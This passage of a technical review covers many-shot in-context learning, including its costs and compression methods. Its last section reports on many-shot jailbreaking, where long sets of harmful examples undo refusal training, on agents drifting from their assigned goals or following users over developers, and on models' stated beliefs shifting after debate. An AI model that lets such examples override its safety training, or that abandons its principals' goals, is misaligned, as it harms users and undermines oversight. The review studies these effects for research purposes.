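|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-VL | 35.2 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Idefics2 | 31.3 | 43.8 | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| VILA-1.5 | 28.0 | 44.2 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| MANTIS | 36.3 | 27.5 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The stored version scored higher in every comparison, though on OK-VQA three of the four margins were under a point. It also used 500 examples, while the prompt held only eight. Comparing it with a prompt that held 400 examples would show how much the averaging loses, but the context windows were too short for that.

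The averages are the same for every question, so the model can't use them to look up a close match. In a test on bird species, the model saw one picture of a species and one of another, and had to decide which matched a third picture. None of the test species had appeared among the stored examples. Qwen-VL's accuracy still rose from 56.5%, near chance, to 80.0%, so it must have picked up from the averages how to compare pictures, rather than facts about particular birds. VILA-1.5, which could already do the task, improved only from 88.4% to 89.7%.

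Fine-tuning Qwen-VL on the same number of examples brought its VizWiz score to 62.0%, 16 points above the stored version, but cut its OK-VQA score from 58.6% to 25.1%. Huang and colleagues found that the stored version kept improving with more data and scored highest on VizWiz with 1,000 examples. A successor, *Where and What Matters* (2025), focuses on choosing where in the model to insert the stored activations.

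### Pictures that contradict what the model expects

Vision-language models often answer that a peacock pictured with three legs has two. The model may be unable to count the legs, or it may be able to count them but rely on its prior that birds have two. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used examples to distinguish these explanations. If the model answers correctly after seeing a few pictures with their correct answers, it could probably already count the legs.

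The five tasks were counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging an object's direction, and judging its position relative to another object. Of the 1,160 pictures, 650 were ordinary and 510 contradicted expectations, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. The prompts held up to 32 examples, balanced across the answers and, where possible, between ordinary and unusual pictures. The table shows how many points 16 examples added for two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

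| Task | 32B, contradictory | 32B, ordinary | 235B, contradictory | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The paper reports overall gains on contradictory pictures of 15.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 27.2 for the largest. These don't quite match the results for individual tasks, which average 17.6 and 22.6 when weighted by the number of pictures, but the pattern is the same with either set of figures. If the examples had only taught the answer format, scores should have risen on both kinds of picture.

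The examples may instead have taught the model to expect strange answers, but the direction task is evidence against this. Every contradictory picture in that task has the answer "up" or "down", so a model could do better on those pictures by giving those answers more often. That should have lowered its accuracy on the ordinary pictures, which hardly fell. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did fall in the leg-counting task, perhaps because the models switched from a reliable shortcut to less reliable counting.

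Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and the 8-billion-parameter model got 11.5 points worse at judging direction in the contradictory pictures. Shuffling the labels in the examples made little difference to small models, so they were barely using the content. Wei and colleagues reported a similar effect of model size with flipped labels in text, although in this task the right answer is visible in the picture.

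Models of around 30 billion parameters from four other families also improved, by 11.5 to 30.3 points across both kinds of picture. Qwen3.5 gained the most, but it started at 44.1%, far below the older Qwen3-VL's 69.9%, so some of its gain may come from learning how to word the answer.

Wang and colleagues also found that, with 16 examples in the prompt, the models' attention shifted away from parts of the image that suggested the expected answer, such as those the model represented as "peacock", and towards the visible legs. With no examples in the prompt, blocking the "peacock" parts raised Gemma 4's leg-counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of random parts helped less. This is better evidence than the attention shift alone, because blocking the suspected cause of the errors reduced them.

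Examples did not give the model a skill it lacked. On plain pictures with 8 to 16 shapes, where no prior interferes, the effect of 16 examples varied with the number of shapes, and accuracy fell for 10 and 15 shapes.

Thirty-two examples are far fewer than the thousands used in the text experiments. The larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples, so nobody yet knows at what point they would stop improving, or whether hundreds of examples could teach counting, which 16 failed to do.

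### Video

A ten-second clip sampled once a second takes 2,560 tokens at Qwen-VL's rate of 256 per image. Fifty such clips would fill a 128,000-token window, and most video experiments use far fewer clips.

*VideoNet* (2026) tested whether models can recognise specialised actions after seeing a few example clips. The clips helped the models only a little and people much more. On an easier version of the test, GPT-5.4 reached 81.0% with three examples, compared with 93.5% for people.

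Models that generate video can also take examples, by continuing a picture that contains solved puzzles. *Thinking with Video* (2025) gave OpenAI's Sora-2 1,000 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, each with several solved grids that follow a hidden rule. Sora-2 produced more answers that were nearly correct, and fewer that were very poor, when it was given all the solved grids instead of just one. One grid often fits several rules, so the extra grids may have helped by ruling some of them out. The result doesn't indicate what a hundred grids would do.

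Generating several videos and taking the majority answer can also reduce errors. In *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026), this worked equally well when added to redesigned picture prompts, and the combination raised accuracy on one visual test by 27.7 points to 68.0%, with 20 videos per question. The redesign changed how the problem looked but added no solved examples. Testing whether examples and repeated sampling reinforce each other in the same way would require an experiment that varies both.

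Agents that act in games or on websites have received the most recorded examples. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026) uses one to four clips across 37 environments, but it cites an earlier benchmark, LMAct, that gave agents up to 512 complete episodes and found diminishing returns. It also cites web-task tests in which agents sometimes did worse after watching a tutorial.

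## What long example sets cost, and how caching and compression reduce it

Bank queries, worked solutions and video clips all become tokens when they are used as examples. The model has to process these tokens once, keep the results in memory, and use those results again for every token it generates. Each of these steps takes more computation or memory as the set of examples gets longer.

The computation needed to process a prompt grows faster than the prompt's length. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token takes about 16 billion arithmetic operations regardless of its position, two for each of the model's 8 billion weights. Attention adds roughly 524,000 operations for each earlier token, so about 30,000 tokens into the prompt, it accounts for half of the computation per token. By this estimate, a 100,000-token prompt takes about 23 times as much computation as a 10,000-token one.

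The second cost, memory, grows in proportion to length. The size of the key-value cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128, and usually 2 bytes per number. That makes 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, for every token. A labelled bank query of 40 tokens takes up 5 MiB, and a full window of 131,072 tokens takes 16 GiB, about as much as the model's weights. Llama-2 7B has 32 key-value heads, so it needs four times as much per token. Llama 3.1 saves the difference by letting four query heads share each key-value head, an arrangement called grouped-query attention.

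(The formula gives about 42 GB for Llama 3 70B at 128,000 tokens. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, put it at 84 GB, which would fit 4 bytes per number rather than the 2 they specify.)

Third, a long example set slows the generation of each new token, because the processor has to fetch the weights and the whole cache from memory. When the context window is full, it moves roughly twice as much data as it would for the weights alone. The extra time hardly matters for a two-word label but adds up over a long chain of reasoning. Large caches also take up memory, so the processor can serve fewer users at once. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the peak output of Llama 8B on one H100 processor fell by a factor of 77 as the context went from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. The drop should be smaller when users share one example set, because they can also share one cache.

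### A thousand questions at a provider's prices

OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives a price of $2.00 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol. Writing a prompt to the cache costs $2.50 per million tokens for 30 minutes of storage or $5.00 for 12 hours, and reading it back costs $0.10 per million.

Suppose a developer has a 100,000-token example set and 1,000 questions. Without a cache, the examples cost 20 cents per question, or $200 in total. With a 12-hour cache, the first question costs 50 cents and each later one costs one cent, for a total of $10.49. Short questions and one-word answers add about 11 cents to either total. But if the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per question, the output costs another $20, nearly twice as much as the cached examples.

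The next table repeats the calculation for other models. The prices for GPT-6 Luna come from an earlier version of OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Google charges for storage by the hour, and its figure assumes 12 hours of storage and a first reading at the ordinary price.

| Model | No cache | With cache |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,000 | $102.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $800 | $41.96 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $200 | $10.49 |
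| Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026 price) | $75 | $8.17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $10 | $1.02 |

Caching saves between 89% and 95% here, but only because the questions arrive close together. On GPT-6.2 Sol, a 30-minute cache pays for itself with the second question and a 12-hour cache with the third. If one question comes in every hour, the 30-minute cache expires before the next question, and the developer pays 25 cents per question instead of 20.

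### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

A fine-tuned model needs only the question in its prompt, so over enough questions the savings cover the cost of training. OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1. At that price, training on the 100,000-token set costs $75 for 30 passes, the number Bertsch and colleagues used, or $7.50 for three. Reading a 30-token question then costs about a hundredth of a cent.

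The table gives the approximate number of questions at which fine-tuning GPT-4.1 becomes cheaper than prompting. The price list omits the untuned GPT-4.1, so the calculation assumes it costs the same per token as the tuned version. If it costs less, prompting stays cheaper up to a larger number of questions.

| Passes in training | GPT-4.1 prompt, no cache | GPT-4.1 prompt, cache | GPT-6.2 Sol prompt, no cache | GPT-6.2 Sol prompt, cache |
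|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 25 | 100 | 38 | 700 |
| 30 | 250 | 1,000 | 380 | 7,500 |

Caching and the number of training passes can each change the break-even point by about a factor of ten, so a general rule such as "fine-tune above a thousand questions" is of little use. OpenAI has also closed fine-tuning to new users and lists only two models for it, both deprecated. Developers who want to fine-tune will increasingly have to use an open model, where they pay for processor time.

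### Sparse attention over blocks of examples

Xiao and colleagues measured that processor time, and designed a method to reduce it called Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention, or DBSA. It uses the block pattern from the attention-masking experiments to save work:

1. Split the examples at random into blocks of 50.
2. Process the blocks with that pattern, in which each attends to only a few others, and store their keys and values.
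3. For each question, rank the blocks with BM25 and take the best 30%, always including the first block.
4. Join the stored pieces, number their positions afresh, and let the question attend to all of them.

With 90,000 tokens of examples, the second step skips more than 90% of the comparisons between examples. Adding a new block of examples later takes the same amount of computation however large the collection is, because each new block attends to a fixed amount of text. But the method doesn't reduce storage. The full 11 GB cache has to stay available, while a LoRA model for the same task takes 0.01 GB.

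The table shows how many questions each method answered per second, one at a time, after the set-up time in brackets.

| Method | Llama-2 7B, 30,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 8B, 90,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New examples for each question, no cache | 0.8 (2 s) | 1.3 (2 s) | 0.4 (2 s) |
| Fixed examples, cached | 1.5 (9 s) | 11.6 (10 s) | 6.8 (13 s) |
| DBSA | 3.4 (6 s) | 12.8 (6 s) | 7.7 (7 s) |
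| LoRA fine-tuning | 6.6 (over 20 min) | 15.8 (over 20 min) | 8.9 (over 40 min) |

DBSA is far faster than processing new examples for every question. Compared with an ordinary cached prompt, it more than doubles the speed of Llama-2 but makes Llama 3.1 only 10% to 13% faster. Llama 3.1 uses grouped-query attention, which already makes its cache four times smaller, so attending to less of the cache saves less time.

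At 90,000 tokens, DBSA is about one point less accurate on average than the full prompt. At 30,000 tokens with Llama-2, the gap is nearly two points on average and six on Clinic-150. (The paper reports an average of 84% for this setting, but its five results average 82%.) Random blocks worked better than blocks of similar examples, which lowered accuracy on Banking-77 from 82.0% to 69.6%. Sorting examples by label caused a similar drop in ordinary prompts.

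These timings also give a break-even point with fine-tuning. For Llama-2, LoRA takes less total time than a cached prompt after about 2,300 questions, and less than DBSA after about 8,400. For Llama 3.1, the figures are 52,000 and 80,000 with the same 30,000 tokens, and 69,000 and 137,000 with 90,000 tokens. The paper gives only minimum training times, so the exact figures would be somewhat higher. Even so, its claim that DBSA stays ahead of fine-tuning beyond 100,000 requests can't be true for Llama-2.

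Xiao and colleagues ran one question at a time, which favors the long prompt over fine-tuning. A busy server answers many questions at once, and a fine-tuned model with 30-token prompts leaves nearly all of the processor's memory free to handle the other questions. A fairer test for a large service would compare the methods at full load.

### Why stored pieces can't simply change places

A cached example depends on its position and the text before it, as well as its own text. Position is easy to correct. Llama and many other models use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each key and query by an angle proportional to the token's position in the prompt. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them. To move an example cached at positions 0 to 39 to positions 4,000 to 4,039, a system rotates each key by another 4,000 steps. Because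 rotations add up, this gives exactly the key that the new position requires, without running the model again.

The influence of earlier text is harder to remove. Above the first layer, a token's key and value already include information from the tokens before it. If an example was cached after a query about lost cards, its keys and values partly reflect that query even when the example is moved elsewhere, and only recomputing them can remove the query's influence.

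Xiao and colleagues tested the effect by reversing the order of the stored blocks and correcting their positions. Average accuracy fell from 83.4% to 79.4%, and accuracy on Clinic-150 fell from 84.6% to 77.2%. When the model processed the reversed prompt from scratch, the average fell only from 86.2% to 85.7%, so most of the loss came from reusing blocks computed in a different order. However, sorting the stored blocks from least to most relevant did not lower average accuracy, which suggests that a cache can tolerate a fair amount of rearrangement short of a complete reversal.

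### Varying the number of examples

*AdapShot* avoids the problem of earlier text by processing every example alone, so that no example carries traces of another. It then decides for each question how many examples to use:

1. Store the keys and values of each example separately.
2. Rank the examples by how strongly the new question attends to them in one chosen layer.
3. After the best 4, 8, 12 and 16 examples, insert a probe that asks the model whether it is confident enough to answer, and record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".
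4. Compute the entropy of each pair, −Σ p·log p, which is high when the two answers are about equally likely.
5. Take the smallest number of examples whose entropy is below a threshold. If there is none, try 20 to 32, and so on.
6. Rotate the stored keys to their new positions and answer the question.

A special attention mask lets the model handle four probes in one pass. In the paper's illustration, all four values in the first round exceeded the 0.65 threshold. In the second round, 28 examples gave 0.623 and 32 gave 0.645, both below the threshold, so the system used 28.

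Entropy is an odd choice because it doesn't depend on which answer is more likely. If the model assigns 95% probability to "No" (it can't answer yet), the entropy is as low as if it assigned 95% to "Yes", so the search would stop in both cases. The probability of "Yes" would be a more sensible signal.

The reported results are still good. On seven tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 65.0%, compared with 52.5% for DBSA, and ran 4.6 times as fast. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, it beat DBSA on two of three tasks but scored 51.2% on QNLI, compared with DBSA's 61.9%. QNLI is a yes-or-no task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, so 51.2% is close to guessing.

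Reusing the cache accounts for little of the speedup. On the three tasks where the researchers switched it off, reuse had shortened the run time by only 2.5% to 10.7%, so most of the speedup must come from using fewer examples. The position correction matters much more for accuracy. Without it, the score on the GSM8K word problems fell from 64.9% to 45.6%, the same as the model scored with no examples.

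Examples processed separately work surprisingly well. In a test by Xiao and colleagues, Llama-2 averaged 9% accuracy when blocks of 50 examples attended only to themselves, against 84% with full attention. One possible reason for the difference is that each separately processed example begins at position 0, which models tend to attend to by default. The tasks also differ, and *AdapShot* has no test with dozens of labels, where attention between examples seemed to matter most.

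### Training a small cache

Instead of picking from a large cache, a developer can train a small one to replace it. Eyuboglu and colleagues call the result a cartridge. It has the form of an ordinary cache for a short prompt, but its keys and values come from training and correspond to no actual text:

1. Choose a length, such as 2,048 tokens, and start with the keys and values of that many tokens from the beginning of the text.
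2. Show the model a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens and have it write a question about the passage and an answer.
3. Run the model on this conversation twice, once with the passage in its prompt and once with only the cartridge.
4. Adjust the cartridge so that the second set of predictions moves closer to the first, and repeat with other passages. The model's weights stay fixed.

If c is the passage, x the conversation and Z the cartridge, training minimises the sum over all tokens of

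D_KL( p(next token | c, x so far) ‖ p(next token | Z, x so far) )

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same. The conversations matter. A cartridge trained simply to predict the text memorised it almost perfectly in 107 times less memory, but the model then did badly on any question other than reciting it.

Across the benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of the full prompt with 38.6 times less memory and 26.4 times the peak throughput. At that ratio, the 16 GiB cache for a full Llama 3.1 8B window would shrink to about 425 MiB. Methods that compress an existing cache without training lost quality at ratios as low as two. A cartridge can also represent text that is too long for the model's window. With a version of Llama that has a 128K-token window, a cartridge for a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook scored 11 points higher on translation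 than a prompt with the book's first 130,000 tokens.

The method takes about half an hour on eight H100 processors for each text, or four processor-hours, while reading the prompt takes seconds. That is reasonable for a company report that hundreds of people will ask about, but less attractive for labelled examples, because Xiao and colleagues trained a LoRA model on about 3,000 of them in less than an hour on one processor.

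Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their recipe on documents, and it might need changes for sets of labelled examples. A passage of 4,096 tokens holds about 100 bank queries from Banking-77, so the cartridge would learn to imitate a model that sees about 100 examples at a time. A 100-example prompt is far from the best on that dataset. Longer passages would probably help, but training would take more compute.

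### Replacing the examples with an operation

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, remove the examples from the prompt altogether and change what the attention heads compute. Their starting point is an exact identity. Let u be a head's output with the examples in the prompt and u′ its output when it can't attend to them. Then

u = w·u′ + b

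where w is the share of attention that goes to everything except the examples, and b is the attention-weighted sum of the examples' values. Suppose that a head gives 75% of its attention to the examples, their values average 10, and the rest of the prompt alone would give an output of 2. Then w is 0.25, b is 7.5, and the output is 0.25 × 2 + 7.5 = 8.

For any one question, this only restates how attention works, but w and b vary little between questions on the same task. Xiong and colleagues therefore run the model on up to 32 unlabelled questions with the examples in place, average w and b across those questions for each head and position, and apply the averages to new questions without the examples. This requires no training, and answering takes about as much computation as it would with no examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, w and b take up about 258 KiB per position, as much as two tokens in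 an ordinary cache.

The table shows percent accuracy with no examples, with eight in the prompt, and with the operator made from the same eight.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, none | Eight | Operator | Llama 3.1 8B, none | Eight | Operator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Translation | 0.0 | 68.8 | 67.2 | 1.6 | 71.1 | 71.9 |
| Reversing a sequence | 0.0 | 67.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0 | 76.6 | 65.6 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 28.1 |
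| GSM8K | 58.8 | 90.8 | 78.6 | 37.9 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| MATH500 | 19.0 | 61.2 | 50.6 | 27.6 | 28.8 | 25.4 |

The operator recovered nearly all of the gain on translation, and 62% and 90% of it on GSM8K. It did much better than older methods that insert a fixed vector, which mostly failed at reversing sequences. Scaling by w seems essential because it keeps part of the output dependent on the new question.

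That dependence weakens as the prompt grows. With many examples, almost all the attention goes to them, so w approaches zero and the fixed b outweighs the question. Accuracy on reversal and duplicate removal rose at first, then fell as the researchers added examples. To fix this, they made a separate operator from each batch of eight examples and averaged the operators. Accuracy then held steady or rose, and with 64 examples it beat the ordinary prompt on duplicate removal.

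But a fixed b, like the averages Huang and colleagues stored for image examples, can't supply the label of an example that closely matches the query. On Banking-77, where a batch of eight covers at most eight of the 77 labels, the averaged operator would probably lose much of what a long prompt provides. Xiong and colleagues didn't test a task of this kind.

### Moving the context into the weights

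Test-time training stores the context in some of the model's weights. As the model reads, it predicts each next token, and the system uses the errors to update those weights. The system can then discard the text. Memory use and the time for each new token stay constant however long the context is.

For a fixed set of labelled examples, this is close to ordinary fine-tuning. The main difference is that developers can build and train a model in advance so that such updates work quickly. Eyuboglu and colleagues discuss two such designs, Titans and TTT. They report that, as of mid-2025, developers had to train these models from scratch, nobody had tried them at large scale, and they recalled details less well than attention. Weaker recall is the most important of these drawbacks for many-shot prompts, if those prompts work partly by lookup.

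The same paper compares storing a text in a model's weights with storing it in the cache. The researchers used their training recipe on LoRA matrices instead of a cartridge. As the matrices grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of similar size, it fell only to 54.3%. At about 0.6 GB, the cartridge also scored 4.5 points higher on translating Kalamang. A model can partly ignore a cache that is irrelevant to the question, whereas changing the weights affects everything the model does.

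### When a shorter prompt is better

All these methods except *AdapShot* are designed to reproduce the effect of a long prompt, including any mistakes it causes. On QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.0% with 256 examples and 66.7% with 1,024. With perfect compression of the longer prompt, the model would still score 66.7%. Cutting the prompt to 256 examples instead raises the score by about 11 points and saves 75% of the memory.

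Examples are also easier to cut than documents, because half of a random example set is still a random example set, while half of a company report is missing half the facts. On TREC, the 75 examples that were nearly enough for Llama-2 were 42 times fewer than the 3,150 that Xiao and colleagues fitted into 90,000 tokens. That is a larger reduction than cartridges achieved on average, and it requires no training or access to the model's internals. Commercial interfaces generally don't let developers rearrange or replace stored keys and values, so the realistic options there are to shorten the prompt and use the provider's own cache.

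On Clinic-150, by contrast, the same model needed 1,000 examples, and a tenfold cut would lose many correct answers. If questions come often enough to keep the examples cached, 1,000 examples of 40 tokens each cost about 0.4 cents per question on GPT-6.2 Sol, so there is little reason to compress them.

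## Long contexts and the behaviour that safety training suppresses

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and to avoid traits such as narcissism. Examples in a prompt can work against that training because they are evidence for a different way of answering. Under the Bayesian law, if the training only lowered the prior of the unwanted behaviour, a limited number of extra examples restores the behaviour to its old level. If the training also lowered P₁, the probability of such answers when the posterior probability of that behaviour is 1, no number of examples restores the old level.

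### Llama before and after instruction tuning

To find out which of these happened in a real model, Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. They used the six data sets from their other tests, with 50 prompts for each. Four (the harmful requests and the three personality questionnaires) contain answers that the tuning should discourage.

The tuned model had a lower fitted prior for the unwanted behaviour on all four. But as the number of examples grew, the fitted weight of that behaviour approached its ceiling in both versions. Arora and colleagues conclude that tuning changed the model's prior but not its ability to learn from context. They suggest this may be because instruction tuning uses so little compute compared with the original training.

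The formula guarantees a rise to the ceiling whenever P₁ is greater than P₂, however low the prior, so the rise is weaker evidence than it seems. The fitted P₁ and the measured probabilities are more informative. The tuned model generally learned better from examples than the original did, but not on the harmful requests. On those requests, tuning may have done more than lower a prior, or the prompts may have been too short for the tuned model to catch up.

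In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found the same general tendency in the leading commercial models of the time. Unwanted behaviour increased with the number of examples, following a power law up to hundreds of examples.

### Two training methods on small models

Arora and colleagues also tested their explanation on the small transformers they had trained on five hidden Markov models. They knew exactly what each transformer had learned, and could try to suppress part of it. They favoured one of the five hidden Markov models and treated the other four as unwanted.

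One method was supervised fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on text from the favoured process alone. The amount of text ranged from 1% to 100% of five passes through the original training data. Past a certain amount, which was higher for larger models, the fitted prior moved abruptly to the favoured process. Small amounts changed the prior strongly but left the models' knowledge of the unwanted processes much the same, though enough training reduced that knowledge too.

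The other method was direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected text. For a preferred text y₊ and a rejected text y₋, it minimises

−log σ( β·log[p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)] − β·log[p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)] )

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength. (The paper's formula lacks the minus sign at the front, without which the training would favour the rejected text.)

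The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If β is 1 and training halves the preferred text's probability but cuts the rejected text's to a tenth, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18 even though the preferred text has become less likely. Something similar happened in the experiment, where DPO lowered the models' probabilities for all five processes, including the favoured one. It also changed the models' knowledge more than supervised fine-tuning did.

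These tests therefore support the claim that training changes only the prior when the training is light supervised fine-tuning. Heavier training or a different method can also change what the model knows. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a newer model with much more extensive safety training could have lost some knowledge as well.

The separation between prior and knowledge also became less reliable after training. The average error of the four curve formulas was about 0.03 on the original small models, 0.07 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.08 to 0.09 after DPO. The Bayesian law fitted slightly worse than the others after both kinds of training. If a curve no longer has the shape that the law assumes, its fitted prior may reflect changes unrelated to expectations. The fits did not prove the Bayesian account even before this training.

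### A work history as a set of examples

When a model works as an agent, its context fills up with situations and its own responses to them. This history can act like a many-shot prompt, even if nobody chose the examples.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a simulated investment fund to measure goal drift, the extent to which an agent's investments departed from its assigned goal. The agent received a goal, such as choosing companies with low carbon emissions, and then traded stocks over many quarters. In the hardest tests, the researchers instructed it to pursue profit first and return to low emissions once the fund reached a certain size. They ran each condition 20 times.

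All four models drifted more after a longer period of chasing profit, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases across 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes kept stocks it should have sold.

A long history puts distance between the instructions and the current decision, but that distance alone can't explain the drift. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit-seeking period with one token repeated to the same total length, and drift was much lower in nearly every case.

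Arike and colleagues then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past responses. But an agent that copies nonsense can't use the trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal. Models that drifted more in this test also tended to drift more in the original, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

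Newer models resist ordinary pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with seven newer models or variants, using 10 runs per condition. When their goal was profit, the models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of messages urging them to consider the environment. The study then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted for 30 quarters, and tracked the new model for the next 10.

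The table summarises this test and two others. In one, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then instructed it to pursue low emissions instead. In the other, the developer's instructions and a user's message gave opposite goals, with no history.

| Model | Taking over a drifting history | New goal after its own history | Developer's goal against the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
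| GPT-5.1 | recovered | followed it | always the developer's |
| GPT-5-mini | recovered | followed it | always the developer's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | recovered partly | followed it | the developer's more often than without thinking |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | some drift | kept the old goal | mostly the user's |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | drift grew | followed it | mostly the user's |
| Qwen3-235B | drift grew | kept the old goal | the developer's more often than any but the GPT models |

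How well a model obeys the developer over the user is a poor predictor of how well it resists a bad history. Qwen was fairly good at obeying the developer but did badly at resisting the history. Gemini ignored the developer's goal when a user contradicted it, but switched goals immediately when the instructions changed. Developers therefore need to test models on long histories directly.

Some of the inherited drift may be inertia. Menon and colleagues calculate drift from everything the fund owns, as

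0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned holdings − misaligned holdings) / total budget

A fund with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. A model that takes over a badly invested fund starts with a high score and has to sell the old stocks to lower it. In a version with a change of goal, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the model to use the whole budget. These models failed to follow instructions, but that is different from adopting the previous agent's goal.

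The results from the study's second environment, a queue of emergency patients, fit this explanation. Most models recovered quickly after taking over the queue, perhaps because an agent can reorder it at once and has no old investments to sell. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task is the main reason. The inherited history in the main trading test came from one run of GPT-4o mini, so another history could give different results.

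The hospital test also shows that drift is not always bad behaviour. The model was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and was pressured to treat the sickest first. A drift score of zero shows that the model followed its instructions, whether or not they were good.

*Drift No More?* (2025) finds that drift in long conversations settles at a stable level, and that reminders of the goal lower that level. A model that gives older text less weight, as models did in the coin-flip experiments, would behave this way, since one recent reminder could offset many earlier turns.

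### Changes in stated beliefs

Conversations and reading can also change a model's opinions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task that filled the context, and then asked the question again. In some tasks, two models debated for 10 rounds or one tried to persuade the other. These tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, with three runs for each pair of models. In other tasks, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political figure, or did its own web research, and answered 51 survey questions.

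The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

A model may change some answers just because someone asks it twice. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so being asked twice probably explains little of the 13.5% it changed after reading.

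GPT-5's 54.7% is harder to interpret as a loss of safety. For the safety questions, Geng and colleagues chose cases in which one model complied and the other refused, so the results don't apply to typical questions. They also report that Claude often refused and was then more likely to persuade its partner that a request was harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes were probably towards greater caution. Changing an answer to a moral dilemma in response to a good argument isn't necessarily wrong either.

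The models' actions changed too. When GPT-5 had to choose a tool or an action that implied a position, 40.6% of its choices were different after a debate. In the persuasion tests, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A test that only asks a model for its opinion could therefore miss part of the effect.

These texts contain arguments and information, so they aren't strictly examples. Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of specific information from the general effect of a long text by removing the sentences most relevant to each question. This made almost no difference for Grok 4 with conservative texts, which changed 90.0% of its answers when intact, 86.7% without the 10 most relevant sentences, and 90.0% without the 200 most relevant. The test used three texts and ten questions, so the 3.3-point difference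 is a single answer.

Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing causes the change and that the relevant sentences alone don't have the same effect. With Grok and the conservative texts, however, 50 of those sentences alone also changed 90.0% of its answers. Either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was enough to change them, as we would expect if a long political text makes the same general point many times.

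Narrow examples in a prompt may also have broad effects. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work by Afonin and others which, according to its title, extends this finding to narrow examples in a prompt. A Bayesian account could explain this if careless answers on one subject are better evidence that the writer is careless in general than that a rule calls for careless answers on that subject. The model would then predict careless answers on other subjects too.

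### Defences

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that training models to resist long sets of bad examples only delayed the unwanted behaviour. Rylan Schaeffer, who worked on the study, writes that fine-tuning raised the number of examples needed to produce the behaviour but did not change the scaling law.

How much protection a delay gives depends on the shape of the curve. Under the Bayesian law, a lower prior adds a fixed amount to the number of examples needed. Under a power law that falls towards zero, training that raises C but leaves α unchanged multiplies that number. With α at 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of examples needed to reach the same loss. A fourfold increase could be useful protection if the examples no longer fit in the context window, but windows have grown by much more than a factor of four.

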